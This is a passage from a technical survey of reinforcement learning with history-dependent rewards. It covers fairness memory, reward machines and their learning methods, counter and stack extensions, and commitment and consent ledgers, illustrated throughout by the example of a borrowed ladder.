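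A goal may also depend on the probabilities of different histories, which no single history shows. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can replace several separate rewards only when the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. This rules out, for example, maximising the smaller of two people's expected rewards. Suppose that a robot has one doughnut and two children to feed. Under that goal, choosing a child at random is better than giving the doughnut to either child outright, because it raises the smaller expected share from zero to half a doughnut. But the random choice always ends in one of the same two histories as the outright choices, so its expected score is an average of their scores and cannot exceed both. Letting the reward depend on earlier events doesn't change this, although the designer could have the robot toss a real coin and include the toss in the history.

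Skalse and Abate also discuss *modal* tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. A log of the agent's movements may not show whether it complied, because it could have had a way back that it never used. For such tasks, the agent needs a model of what was possible as well as a record of what happened.

### Fair shares over time

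Dividing things fairly is a practical case in which an agent must remember. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two plans for sending 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries over four months. One sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. Under both plans each country ends up with 40,000 doses, but halfway through the first plan A has 40,000 and B has none. The paper therefore lets a designer assess fairness at the end, at regular intervals, at every step or at chosen moments.

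In their model, each history has a status vector, such as the number of doses each country has received, and a function turns that vector into a fairness score. They prove that finite memory can make the status depend only on the present enlarged state if and only if the status has finitely many possible values and, for each value, a finite-state machine can recognise the histories that lead to it. An unlimited running total fails this condition, as the unlimited debt did.

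Their main experiment simulates a shop that bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and the agent chooses who gets the doughnut. If that person is absent, the doughnut goes to waste and the reward is 0. Otherwise, the reward is the sum of log(n + 1) over all customers, where n is the number of doughnuts a customer has had so far. This favours customers who have had few, because going from 0 to 1 adds more than going from 9 to 10. Alamdari and colleagues compared several kinds of memory:

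| Method | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|
| Full | Each customer's count |
| Min | Each count minus the smallest count |
| Reset | Each count, returning to zero whenever all are equal |
| RNN | Whatever a recurrent neural network learns to retain |
| FairQCM | The same counts as Full, with extra training examples |

The Full memory is large because there are about 97 million ways for five customers to have received up to 100 doughnuts between them. Min and Reset are smaller, but they discard information the reward depends on. They treat "one doughnut each" and "none yet" as the same, although these histories earn different rewards and so fail the test for equivalence.

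FairQCM, the paper's own algorithm, deals with the size of the memory by learning more from each step. Before every real step, the agent chooses other values that its memory might have had. After the step, it works out how each would have changed and what reward would have followed. It then learns from these invented experiences as well as the real one. For example, when it serves a customer who has had two doughnuts, it also learns about serving the same customer after three or four. This is valid because the counts don't affect who comes to the counter. The agent must choose the other values before the step, because if it invented extra experiences only after winning a lottery, it would overestimate the chance of winning.

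FairQCM achieved the highest fairness scores of the learned methods over ten runs of 1,000 training episodes, and the recurrent network beat some of the hand-designed memories. The same pattern appeared in a simulation of a bank lending to two groups with different credit scores. The fairness score there depended only on the difference between the numbers of loans to each group, which is exactly what Min stores. FairQCM used Min's memory in that experiment and Full's in the doughnut shop, so extra memory does not explain its higher scores. The invented experiences may not fully explain them either, because in the doughnut shop FairQCM also trained on batches of 2,048 examples, while Full, Min and Reset used batches of 64.

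The method would suit the ladder example well. Suppose a robot sells a ladder it was free to sell and receives a reward of 5. If its designers have written down the rules for updating the memory and assigning the reward, the robot can compute that the same sale would have earned −5 if the memory had been "on loan". It can therefore learn the penalty for a breach without committing one.

### Letting the past fade

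Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, object that running totals grow for as long as the agent operates. They propose to shrink each person's total a little at every step before adding what the person has just received:

new total = γ × old total + latest benefit

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If nobody can receive more than *u* in one step, the total never exceeds *u*/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a maximum benefit of 1, the limit is 100, however long the agent runs. An ordinary total could reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps.

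Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten recipients and two items to hand out at each step. Two of the recipients consistently benefited more from an item than the others usually did, so an agent that maximised only efficiency would keep favouring them. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and ran each configuration ten times. Agents with complete totals learned to share fairly in episodes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps, they did no better than agents with no memory, while agents with fading totals still kept inequality low.

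The paper attributes the failure to the growing number of states. Each agent also had only 100 complete episodes to learn from when episodes were longest, compared with 10,000 when they were shortest. The agents with fading totals succeeded with the same 100, so they clearly learned more easily, but rescaling the large totals or training for longer might have helped the other agents too.

Replacing complete totals with fading ones also changes what counts as fair. Kumar and Yeoh defend this change partly on grounds of fairness. If Alice is the only recipient for ten steps and Bob then joins, an agent with complete totals may give Bob nearly everything until he catches up, which seems unfair to Alice. Their argument does not apply to debts. If a debt of 100 euros faded by one per cent a day, the household would owe only about 50 euros after 69 days without having repaid anything.

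### Remembering a partner's conduct

The test for equivalent histories covers what the agent's rewards depend on, but memory can be useful even when every reward is Markovian, because other agents may respond to the past. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-player game. In the first step, player A may help player B, in which case A loses 0.1 in reward and B gains 1. In the second step, B may help A, in which case A gains 9 and B loses nothing. B also receives 10 in the second step with probability one half, whatever either player does.

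The paper looks for Nash equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. If B's policy can depend only on the current state, A has no reason to help, because helping cannot affect what B does later. If B can remember the first step, B can choose to help A only if A helped.

| B's policy in the second step | A helps first? | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
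|---|---|---|---|
| Never help | No | 0 | 5 |
| Always help | No | 9 | 5 |
| Help only if A helped | Yes | 8.9 | 6 |

Memory raises B's highest equilibrium payoff from 5 to 6, and the highest combined payoff from 14 to 14.9. It doesn't raise A's highest payoff, because A would do slightly better with a partner who always helped. Lu and colleagues checked every equilibrium without randomised choices and found only two other outcomes, in which B helps in just one of the two possible second-step states.

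The result depends on B losing nothing by helping. If helping left B even slightly worse off, B would refuse in the last step whatever A had done, and A, foreseeing this, would not help in the first. Longer relationships can support favours that require some sacrifice, because each side has something to lose later. For example, a neighbour who lends tools only to people who returned the last one relies on borrowers wanting to borrow again.

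Lu and colleagues also tried money as a compact memory of past favours. Two learning agents took turns for 20 steps, and on each turn the active agent could give up 1 unit of reward to give the other 100. Without money, both learned never to help and earned nothing. When each agent started with one token to spend on the other's help, they passed a token back and forth, helped on all ten of their turns, and each earned 10 × 100 − 10 × 1 = 990. The rules obliged an agent that had accepted a token to help, so the experiment did not test whether either would keep a bargain voluntarily. The tokens also record very little of the history, since each agent holds one at the end whether they have helped each other ten times or never.

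## Reward machines

A reward machine combines a history-dependent reward with the memory needed to compute it. It reads events such as "lend" and "return" as they happen, keeps track of the current state and gives a reward at each step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give the standard definition and several ways for agents to learn with such machines, building on their 2018 conference paper. Their premise is that someone has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

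### The parts of a machine

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and moves between them by a fixed rule. A reward machine has five parts:

- a finite set of machine states, some of which may end the task
- an initial machine state, u₀
- a list of named events that the agent can detect
- a transition rule, δᵤ, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred
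- a reward rule, δᵣ, which gives the reward for the step

In a *simple* reward machine, the reward depends only on the machine state and the events. In the general version, each machine state selects an ordinary reward function, which can also depend on the environment and the agent's action. A designer needs the general version to add, for example, a small penalty for every forceful movement.

The machine takes events as input, not camera images, so a *labelling function*, L, has to turn images into events. It takes an environment state s, an action a and the next environment state s′, and returns the set of events that occurred in that step.

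In the main example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot moves around a grid of offices. The reward machine starts in state u₀ and switches to u₁ when the robot picks up coffee. If the robot then reaches the right office, it earns a reward of 1 and the task ends. If it steps on a decoration at any point, the task ends with no reward.

### A machine for the loan

A machine for the borrowed ladder can use four states. It is in "free" if nobody has lent the household a ladder, "owed" while a loan is running, "settled" once the loan has properly ended, and "breached" if the household has sold the ladder or kept it too long. The events are "lend", "return", "release" (the neighbour says the household can keep the ladder), "sell" and "deadline" (Friday ends). As before, a sale earns 5 and a breach costs 10, so selling a borrowed ladder earns −5. Each cell gives the next machine state and the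 reward:

| Machine state | lend | return | release | sell | deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | owed, 0 | free, 0 | free, 0 | free, 5 | free, 0 |
| owed | owed, 0 | settled, 0 | settled, 0 | breached, −5 | breached, −10 |
| settled | owed, 0 | settled, 0 | settled, 0 | settled, 5 | settled, 0 |
| breached | breached, 0 | settled, 4 | settled, 0 | breached, −5 | breached, 0 |

If nothing on the list happens, the machine stays in its current state and the reward is 0. The following table traces two weeks, the first in which the neighbour gives up his claim on Tuesday and the second in which he does not.

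| Day | First week | Machine and reward | Second week | Machine and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | lend | free → owed, 0 | lend | free → owed, 0 |
| Tuesday | release | owed → settled, 0 | nothing | owed → owed, 0 |
| Wednesday | sell | settled → settled, 5 | sell | owed → breached, −5 |
| Friday | deadline | settled → settled, 0 | deadline | breached → breached, 0 |

On Wednesday morning in both weeks, the shed looks the same and the robot does the same thing, but it gets a reward of 5 in the first week and −5 in the second.

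The rewards in the machine's last row affect what a robot does after it has missed the deadline. If a sale in "breached" earned 5, the robot would have good reason to sell the ladder. If a late return earned nothing, it would have no reason to take the ladder back. "Free" and "settled" respond to every event in the same way, so the smallest possible machine would merge them. This machine keeps them separate only so that people can read it more easily.

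The table also assumes that events come one at a time. The full transition rule needs an entry for each of the 32 possible sets of the five events, including the empty set. If the neighbour releases the ladder in the same step as the buyer drives off with it, the designer has to decide which came first. The machine also does not record events that are not on the list. For example, if someone takes the neighbour's ladder without asking, this machine stays in "free" and the robot earns 5 for selling it.

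### Pairing the machine with the environment

A reward machine is a form of state augmentation, in which the agent's state becomes the pair (s, u) of an environment state s and a machine state u. Toro Icarte and colleagues write the transition probabilities of the pairs as follows:

Pr((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = Pr(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

The labelling function determines the events from s, a and s′, and the events and u determine u′. The reward also depends only on s, u, a and s′. Since neither u′ nor the reward depends on anything else from earlier steps, the pairs (s, u) form an ordinary MDP, and any policy earns the same expected total reward in it as in the original problem. If the shed and its surroundings have ten environment states, combining them with the loan machine's four states gives 40 pairs.

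The method assumes that the environment's own transitions are Markovian. It also works only if the agent can see the machine state when it chooses an action. If the designer uses the machine to assign rewards but shows the agent only the shed, the agent still cannot tell the two Wednesdays apart.

One machine state is enough for any Markovian reward. With more states, a machine can express any reward that depends on history only through a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. One such pattern is a loan, then anything except a return or a release, then a sale.

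### Learning with a machine

The simplest method runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the pairs. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the total reward to expect from taking action a in the pair (s, u) and acting well afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

r + γ × max q(s′, u′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and "max" selects the best next action a′. Suppose the estimate for selling the ladder while the machine is in "owed" starts at 0, each update moves it halfway to its target, and no reward follows the sale. The first wrongful sale moves the estimate to −2.5, and a second would move it to −3.75. After one wrongful sale, the robot rates selling below leaving the ladder alone, but it has to make that sale to learn this.

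*Counterfactual experiences for reward machines*, or CRM, removes the need for that sale in the same way as FairQCM, the algorithm from the doughnut shop. After every real step, it also learns from what would have happened in each of the other machine states, so one proper sale in "free" produces four updates. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a robot that wanders into the office before it has any coffee. With plain Q-learning, the robot learns only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. With CRM, it also learns the way to the office, which it will need later.

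Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof requires the environment to behave the same way in every machine state. This can fail in the loan example, because whether the neighbour knocks on Friday depends on whether there is a loan. If nothing in the environment state predicts the knock, CRM will copy knocks from weeks with a loan into its invented experience of weeks without one. Plain Q-learning on the pairs avoids this error because it learns about each machine state only from real experience of that state.

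*Reward shaping* adds small rewards along the way. It gives each pair a number called a potential, Φ, and adds γΦ(next pair) − Φ(current pair) to every reward. To choose the potentials, the algorithm treats the machine by itself as a small MDP in which the agent can make any event happen at will. Each pair's potential is minus the value of its machine state in this MDP. With γ = 0.9, the coffee machine's potentials are −0.9 before the robot has coffee, −1 afterwards, and 0 once the task has ended. Each step without coffee then earns an extra 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 and each step with coffee an extra 0.1, so the robot gets slightly more per step once it has made progress.

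Stepping on a decoration ends the task and brings an added reward of 0.9 at once. This does not favour breaking decorations, because a robot that finishes later receives the same discounted total over several steps, whether or not it delivers the coffee. The added rewards therefore do not change the best policy.

The last method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), trains a separate policy for each move between machine states, such as getting from u₀ to u₁, and a higher-level policy that chooses which move to attempt next. This often makes learning faster, but each smaller policy is trained to finish its own part as quickly as possible, so a robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even when a slightly more distant one is on the way to the office.

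### The first experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods in two grid worlds and two simulations with continuous movement. In the office grid, they ran each method 60 times on four tasks, including delivering both coffee and mail without breaking anything. CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally. HRM was faster at first but settled on slightly worse policies, and plain Q-learning was well behind both. The methods ranked in the same order, with larger gaps, on ten crafting tasks in a grid based on Minecraft. Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the grids but made HRM worse, for reasons the researchers could not identify, and it did not help in the continuous simulations.

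The methods differed most clearly on a simulated running robot with six joints. The robot had 1,000 steps to run laps between two points and earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap, minus a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, robots with CRM averaged nine laps and robots with HRM about six. The HRM robots ran at full speed to each end and overshot, while the CRM robots learned to brake before the turn. A learner on the plain pairs was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

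HRM did better on a second task, in which the robot had to pass a series of points and earned a reward only at the last. HRM completed the task in fewer than 90 steps. CRM completed it in about 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable, because imagining other machine states helps little if almost none of them leads to a reward.

The extra learning from each step also takes time. The average training times were:

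| Setting | Plain pairs | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Moving balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Running robot, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

This is a good tradeoff if real experience is scarce or dangerous. In all these experiments, however, the researchers supplied a correct machine and an error-free labelling function.

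### Where machines come from

A designer who writes a reward machine by hand can forget things, such as the event for theft missing from the loan machine above. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines do not solve this problem, though the machines may make it easier to specify behaviour that extends over time.

A designer can also write the goal in a formal language and have a program translate it into a reward machine. Camacho and others showed in 2019 how to do this for several common languages, including versions of temporal logic. The earlier rule for a running loan, "lent, and neither returned nor released since", becomes a machine with two states, one for when the rule is true and one for when it is false. The designer still has to think of everything that matters but doesn't have to fill in the table.

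If nobody can write the goal down, an agent may be able to learn the reward machine from the rewards it receives. Gaon and Brafman used the L* algorithm to do this, as did Rens and Raskin (2020) in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*. L* builds the machine using two kinds of query. In one, it submits a sequence of events and receives the rewards that follow. In the other, it proposes a complete machine and receives a counterexample if the machine is wrong.

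In Rens and Raskin's example, an agent meets a person with a treasure map. The agent can sell the map to a jeweller, or hire a guide, find the treasure and sell that instead. It answers the query "map, guide, treasure, second jeweller" by doing these things in order and noting the rewards, which are 10, 25, 90 and 35. Nobody is available to check a complete machine, so the agent tests it on a selection of sequences. A finite selection can make the agent certain that the machine is correct only if it knows an upper limit on the number of machine states. The agent must also be able to start again at any time.

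These conditions are hard to meet for a loan. The robot cannot make the neighbour lend it a ladder, and to fill in the "owed" row of the table, it would have to sell one borrowed ladder and keep another past its deadline. Learning from rewards is therefore better suited to a simulation than to a household.

People's preferences about imagined cases can supply some of the same information without a breach. Suppose someone prefers that the robot sell the ladder after "lend, release" but leave it alone after "lend". By the two-histories test, these histories need different machine states. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a designer draw the machine's states and arrows and the agent learn the rewards from demonstrations.

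The newest approach, *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), uses a large language model to write the events and the machine from a description of the task in ordinary language. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, does the labelling. In 114 of 120 attempts, the generated machine was equivalent to one written by an expert, and the other six were malformed. When the language model received the experts' list of events, it succeeded in all 120.

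Parac and Ardon then trained agents from images in three simulated settings, using a fixed collection of past behaviour. They compared RM-VLM with imitation of that behaviour and with two methods that ask a vision-language model to judge the whole task. The table gives success rates on five of the twelve tasks, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Best method without a machine | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|
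| Grid: visit a red, then a green, then a blue triangle | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Grid: visit six objects, keeping to a fixed order of colours | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm: open a drawer and a window | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm: close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 3D room: pick up a ball, a box, then another ball | 0.44 | 0.93 |

RM-VLM did better on all twelve tasks. But the agents trained with the experts' reward machines instead of the generated ones, so the experiment tested the labelling and the learning, not the first step of generating the machines.

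In a smaller test that helps to explain the gap, Parac and Ardon gave the vision-language model shuffled images of an agent that reached a triangle and then a circle, and asked it to score the agent's progress in each. The correlation between the scores and the true order of the images was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when the grid displayed visited objects in yellow, and to 0.99 when the researchers used the model's own detection of the triangle to split the episode in two. The yellow marks made the relevant history visible in the current image, and a reward machine supplies the same information without the marks.

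### Mislabelled events

The loan machine is only as reliable as its labelling function. To detect "lend", the function has to recognise a few words spoken over a fence and distinguish a real loan from a joke. Errors also last longer than they would with a Markovian reward, where a misreading affects only one step. If the function misses "lend" on Monday, the machine is still in "free" on Wednesday and rewards the robot for selling the ladder.

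The usual remedy is to keep a probability for each machine state instead of a single current state. Suppose that the neighbour lends something on one day in 100, and that the detector for "lend" catches 95% of real loans and gives a false alarm on 5% of other days. Over 10,000 days, it will make about 95 correct detections and 495 false alarms, so the chance that a reported loan is real is 95/590, or about 16%. After one report, a robot that was sure the state was "free" gives 84% to "free" and 16% to "owed".

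If the robot only maximises expected reward, it will still sell the ladder, because the expected reward from selling is 0.84 × 5 − 0.16 × 5 = 3.4. Tracking the uncertainty lets the robot recognise that the ladder may belong to someone else, but it does not determine how much risk of selling another person's property is acceptable. Asking the neighbour would take very little effort.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) uses such probabilities both to learn the machine and to act on it. Its method, PROB-IRM, draws many possible event sequences from each uncertain one and looks for a short machine that fits most of them. It learns a new machine when the current one no longer accounts for what the agent sees.

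The tests covered three tasks in the office grid, with detections correct with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. When only the detector for the first event was noisy, agents that had to learn the machine often did as well as agents with a handwritten one. They did worse on the second-hardest task at 0.5 and on the hardest at both 0.8 and 0.5. When every detector was noisy, even the easiest task became impractical below a probability of about 0.75, and at 0.5 the runs did not finish within 24 hours. The method also assumes that the agent always learns for certain whether an episode ended in success or failure. For loans, someone would have to tell the robot afterwards which sales had been wrong.

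Parac and Ardon's results suggest that probabilities alone are not enough. On the drawer-and-window task, trusting every label gave a success rate of 0.59, and a standard method of tracking probabilities gave 0.49. Their version adds knowledge of which events are possible at a given time, such as that nobody can open a locked drawer, and it reached 0.98, as high as with perfect labels. Similarly, nobody can return a ladder that was never lent, so an apparent return is evidence that the robot missed an earlier loan.

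On the closing-and-locking task, Parac and Ardon's version reached only 0.53, compared with 0.97 with perfect labels, because the vision-language model was poor at recognising a closed drawer or window. The method also requires each detector's error rates, which the researchers estimated from episodes with correct labels.

### Noisy rewards

Rewards can be noisy even when the events are clear. This causes little trouble for an agent that already has the right machine, since Q-learning averages over the noise, but it can prevent an agent from learning the machine. Suppose that a ladder sells for anything between 4 and 6, and that the robot earns 4.3 in one week and 5.6 in another after exactly the same events. A reward machine always issues the same reward for the same events, so no machine fits both weeks. If the events differ between weeks, the learner may add machine states to explain a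 small difference in reward that is only due to a change in price.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, describes reward machines that output a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed number. The algorithm requires a bound, ε, on how far a reward can be from its average. It looks for the smallest machine whose average rewards are all within ε of the observed rewards, starting with one state and adding more only if no smaller machine fits. With ε = 1, an average of 5 fits observed rewards of both 4.3 and 5.6.

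Corazza and colleagues tested the algorithm on a mining task and a farming task, with ten runs each, and it learned the best policy in both. An earlier method designed for exact rewards kept proposing larger machines until it ran out of time. A third method, which repeated each surprising episode to average out the noise, was slower on the mining task and stopped making progress on the farming task, where the same episode rarely happens twice. Without noise, all three did equally well.

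The algorithm assumes that the noise in one reward is too small to hide the difference between others. Suppose the robot also sells antiques, for rewards anywhere from −10 to 10. Then ε must be 10. An average reward of 0 for selling the ladder is then consistent with both the 5 for a proper sale and the −5 for a breach, so the smallest machine would no longer distinguish a gift from a loan.

### Counting a debt

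As Toro Icarte and colleagues note, a reward machine cannot count without limit, so it cannot track the unlimited debt described earlier.

The simplest reply is to add a counter. "Borrow" adds one and "repay" subtracts one if the counter is above zero. When the robot announces that the account is settled, the machine checks whether the counter is zero and gives a reward of 1 if it is and −1 if it is not:

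| Event | borrow | borrow | borrow | repay | repay | announce | repay | announce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter afterwards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With a counter, the machine itself needs only one state. Bester and others introduced machines with counters in 2024, calling them counting reward automata. But the agent's state then includes the counter's value, so if a household might owe up to 1,000 euros, the agent has 1,001 times as many states to learn about.

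### Nested obligations

A counter does not record who is owed what. Suppose the neighbour lends the ladder to the household, the household lends it to a cousin, and the cousin lends it to a friend. Each borrower must return the ladder to the person who lent it, so it has to go back along the same chain. A robot returning the ladder needs to know who to take it to next, but a counter records only that there are three loans.

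A stack does what is needed. It is a list in which one can add, read or remove only the top item. Each loan adds the lender's name and each return removes it:

| Event | Stack afterwards (top first) | Where the ladder must go next |
|---|---|---|
| neighbour lends to household | neighbour | neighbour |
| household lends to cousin | household, neighbour | household |
| cousin lends to friend | cousin, household, neighbour | cousin |
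| friend returns it | household, neighbour | household |
| cousin returns it | neighbour | neighbour |
| household returns it | empty | nowhere |

In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) add a stack of this kind to a reward machine. The stack can also count, for example by storing a debt of three euros as three identical tokens. Varricchione and colleagues show how to convert any machine with one counter into one that counts with a stack.

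The agent can learn a policy that reads the whole stack or one that reads only the top few items, which has far fewer possible inputs. For example, if there are four possible items and the stack can hold up to 20 of them, the whole stack has about 1.5 trillion possible contents, while the top item has only five possible values, counting an empty stack as one.

The main test is a maze where the agent must find a treasure and return by exactly the same route. The stack records each move on the way in, and the agent needs only the top item to find its way back, because it has to reverse the latest move first. Agents that saw only the top item solved mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares, while agents that saw the whole stack solved only the 5 × 5 maze.

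Varricchione and colleagues also tried counting machines, which had to store the whole route as a single number. With these machines, one learning method solved the smallest maze and another solved none, partly because the counters could change only by fixed amounts. Updating a large number therefore took many operations, and episodes ran out of time. On a task that only required counting, the best agent with a counter did about as well as the best agent with a stack.

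In another test, agents had to touch eight numbered balls and then respond to each number, odd or even, in reverse order. An agent with a stack succeeded reliably on both maps. An agent with a recurrent neural network, which had to learn what to remember, improved on the smaller map but failed on the larger one. The comparison favours the stack because the researchers had built the structure of the task into the machine.

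An agent sometimes needs to see more than the top item on the stack. In a further test by Varricchione and colleagues, an agent had to order the right amount of soap for between one and five paint stains, with one item on the stack for each stain. Agents did better the more items they could see, and only the one that could see all five always ordered correctly. Similarly, a robot that sees only the top token of a debt knows that the household owes something, but not how much money to take to the neighbour.

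A stack also requires the most recent obligation to end first. If the household runs up unlimited debts to two neighbours and repays them in any order, the tokens for one debt may lie underneath the tokens for the other, and no machine with a single stack can keep track of both. A machine with two counters can, but it can also in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, and an agent that learns with one has to learn about every combination of the two debts.

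## Explicit records of commitments and consent

An agent with commitments to several people can record each commitment separately, so that it can close one without changing the others. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the field that studies how independent programs interact, have worked out what such a record should contain. *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) deals with open environments such as the internet, where different companies build the agents and nobody can assume that another agent is honest. An agent's beliefs are hidden in such an environment, but its commitments follow from the messages it has sent, which the recipients can check.

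### The parts of a commitment

The usual notation is C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). As *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* defines it, the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. Suppose that on Sunday the household tells the neighbour that if he lends them his ladder, they will return it by the end of Friday. The entry is:

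C(household, neighbour, he lends the ladder, the ladder is back by the end of Friday)

Fornara and Colombetti, whose design also appears in *A Commitment-Based Approach to Agent Communication* (2004), call the antecedent the "condition" and the consequent the "content". Each commitment also has an identifier and a field for its current state. The identifier is necessary when two people have more than one loan between them.

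*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes adding a version number to the record, so that a suggestion to return the ladder on Thursday instead of Friday doesn't overwrite the terms both sides accepted. It also links each commitment to the others that support it. If the household lends the neighbour's ladder to a cousin, its promise to return the ladder is linked to the cousin's promise to bring it back. When the cousin is late, a robot can follow the link and see that the promise to the neighbour is at risk.

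The computer scientist Munindar Singh set out the assumptions behind much of this work in *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (1999). One of them is that commitments hold "in the world, not in the mind of any agent". A ledger entry therefore describes the commitment and can be wrong.

### The life cycle

A commitment changes state through a small number of operations, which Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, defines in a line each. The table adds who may normally perform them:

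| Operation | Who may perform it | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment becomes active but conditional | The household makes its offer on Sunday |
| Detach | Whoever makes the antecedent true | The commitment becomes unconditional | The neighbour lends the ladder on Monday |
| Discharge | Debtor | The commitment is satisfied | The household takes the ladder back |
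| Cancel | Debtor | The commitment ends, possibly as a violation | The household announces that it won't return the ladder |
| Release | Creditor | The commitment ends without a violation | The neighbour says they can keep it |
| Delegate | Debtor | Someone else becomes the debtor | A cousin agrees to take the ladder back |
| Assign | Creditor | Someone else becomes the creditor | The neighbour asks them to return it to his sister |

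The effect of cancelling depends on when it happens. If the household withdraws its offer on Sunday evening, before the neighbour has lent anything, the commitment ends. If it cancels on Tuesday, it violates the commitment. If the neighbour releases the household on either day, the commitment ends without a violation. In Singh's account, a debtor who delegates a commitment remains ultimately responsible for it, so if the cousin loses the ladder, the neighbour can still hold the household responsible.

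A commitment can also be expired or pending. It expires if its antecedent can no longer come true, for example because the neighbour sells the ladder before lending it. It is pending while the debtor has suspended it.

An agent must also ignore operations by people who have no power to perform them. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that chat assistants make to members of a team. It allows three kinds of people to release a promise: the creditor, anyone the creditor has named to decide, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. Outranking the creditor does not give a manager this power. A second-hand report that the creditor has released the promise is only evidence of a release, so the agent should ask the creditor.

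Two honest parties can have different ledgers. Suppose the household leaves the ladder in the neighbour's garden while he is away. The household marks the commitment as satisfied, but he doesn't see the ladder behind the hedge, so his entry stays open. The ledgers alone aren't enough to determine who is right, because that depends on where the household put the ladder and what the two sides had agreed would count as returning it.

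### Deriving a debt from dated events

An agent does not have to store "the ladder is owed" as a separate entry. It can store dated events and derive the debt from them when it needs to. The event calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, provides a way to do this. It uses the term *fluent* for a fact that can be true at one time and false at another, and its main expressions are:

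- Happens(e, t): event e happens at time t
- Initiates(e, f): event e makes fluent f true
- Terminates(e, f): event e makes fluent f false
- HoldsAt(f, t): fluent f is true at time t

For loans, a designer writes three rules:

Initiates(lend(x, y, item), owes(y, x, item))

Terminates(return(y, x, item), owes(y, x, item))

Terminates(release(x, y, item), owes(y, x, item))

Under the general rule for persistence, HoldsAt(f, t) is true if some event at an earlier time t₁ initiated f and no event between t₁ and t terminated it.

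Suppose the log contains only Happens(lend(neighbour, household, ladder), Monday 10:00), and a buyer calls at noon on Wednesday. The robot looks for an event that initiates owes(household, neighbour, ladder) and finds Monday's loan. It then looks for a return or a release between then and Wednesday noon, and finds neither. The household therefore still owes the ladder, even though the log has no entry for Tuesday or Wednesday. If the neighbour releases the household at 9:00 on Thursday, the robot adds that event. A query about whether the household owes the ladder on Friday then fails, while the same query for Wednesday still succeeds.

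The "since" rule from earlier gives the same answers about the present as a dated log, using a single yes-or-no variable, but the agent can correct a log when it learns about a past event late. Suppose the robot sells the ladder on Wednesday, and on Saturday it learns that on Tuesday the neighbour had told someone else in the household that they could keep it. With a log, the robot inserts the release on Tuesday, repeats the derivation for Wednesday and finds that the sale was proper. With one variable, it could change today's value to "ours" but could not tell from that whether the sale was a breach. The disadvantage of a log is that it grows with every event.

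### Consent with scope, expiry and withdrawal

Consent takes the same form, with more conditions. The neighbour tells the robot at 9:00 on Monday that it may enter his garden to return things, until 18:00 on Friday. The log entry is:

Happens(grant(neighbour, robot, enter garden, to return things, until Friday 18:00), Monday 9:00)

An act is permitted at time t if an earlier grant covers that act and purpose, t is before the expiry time, and nobody entitled to withdraw the grant has done so in between. If the neighbour withdraws his consent at noon on Tuesday, the robot gets the following answers:

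| Act | Time | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter to return the ladder | Monday 17:00 | Yes | The grant covers it and is still in force |
| Enter to pick apples | Monday 17:30 | No | Outside the scope |
| Enter to return a hose | Wednesday 11:00 | No | Withdrawn on Tuesday |

Without the withdrawal, the robot could have returned the hose on Wednesday, but its permission would still have run out on Friday evening. Monday's visit stays permitted because its status is derived only from events before 17:00 that day.

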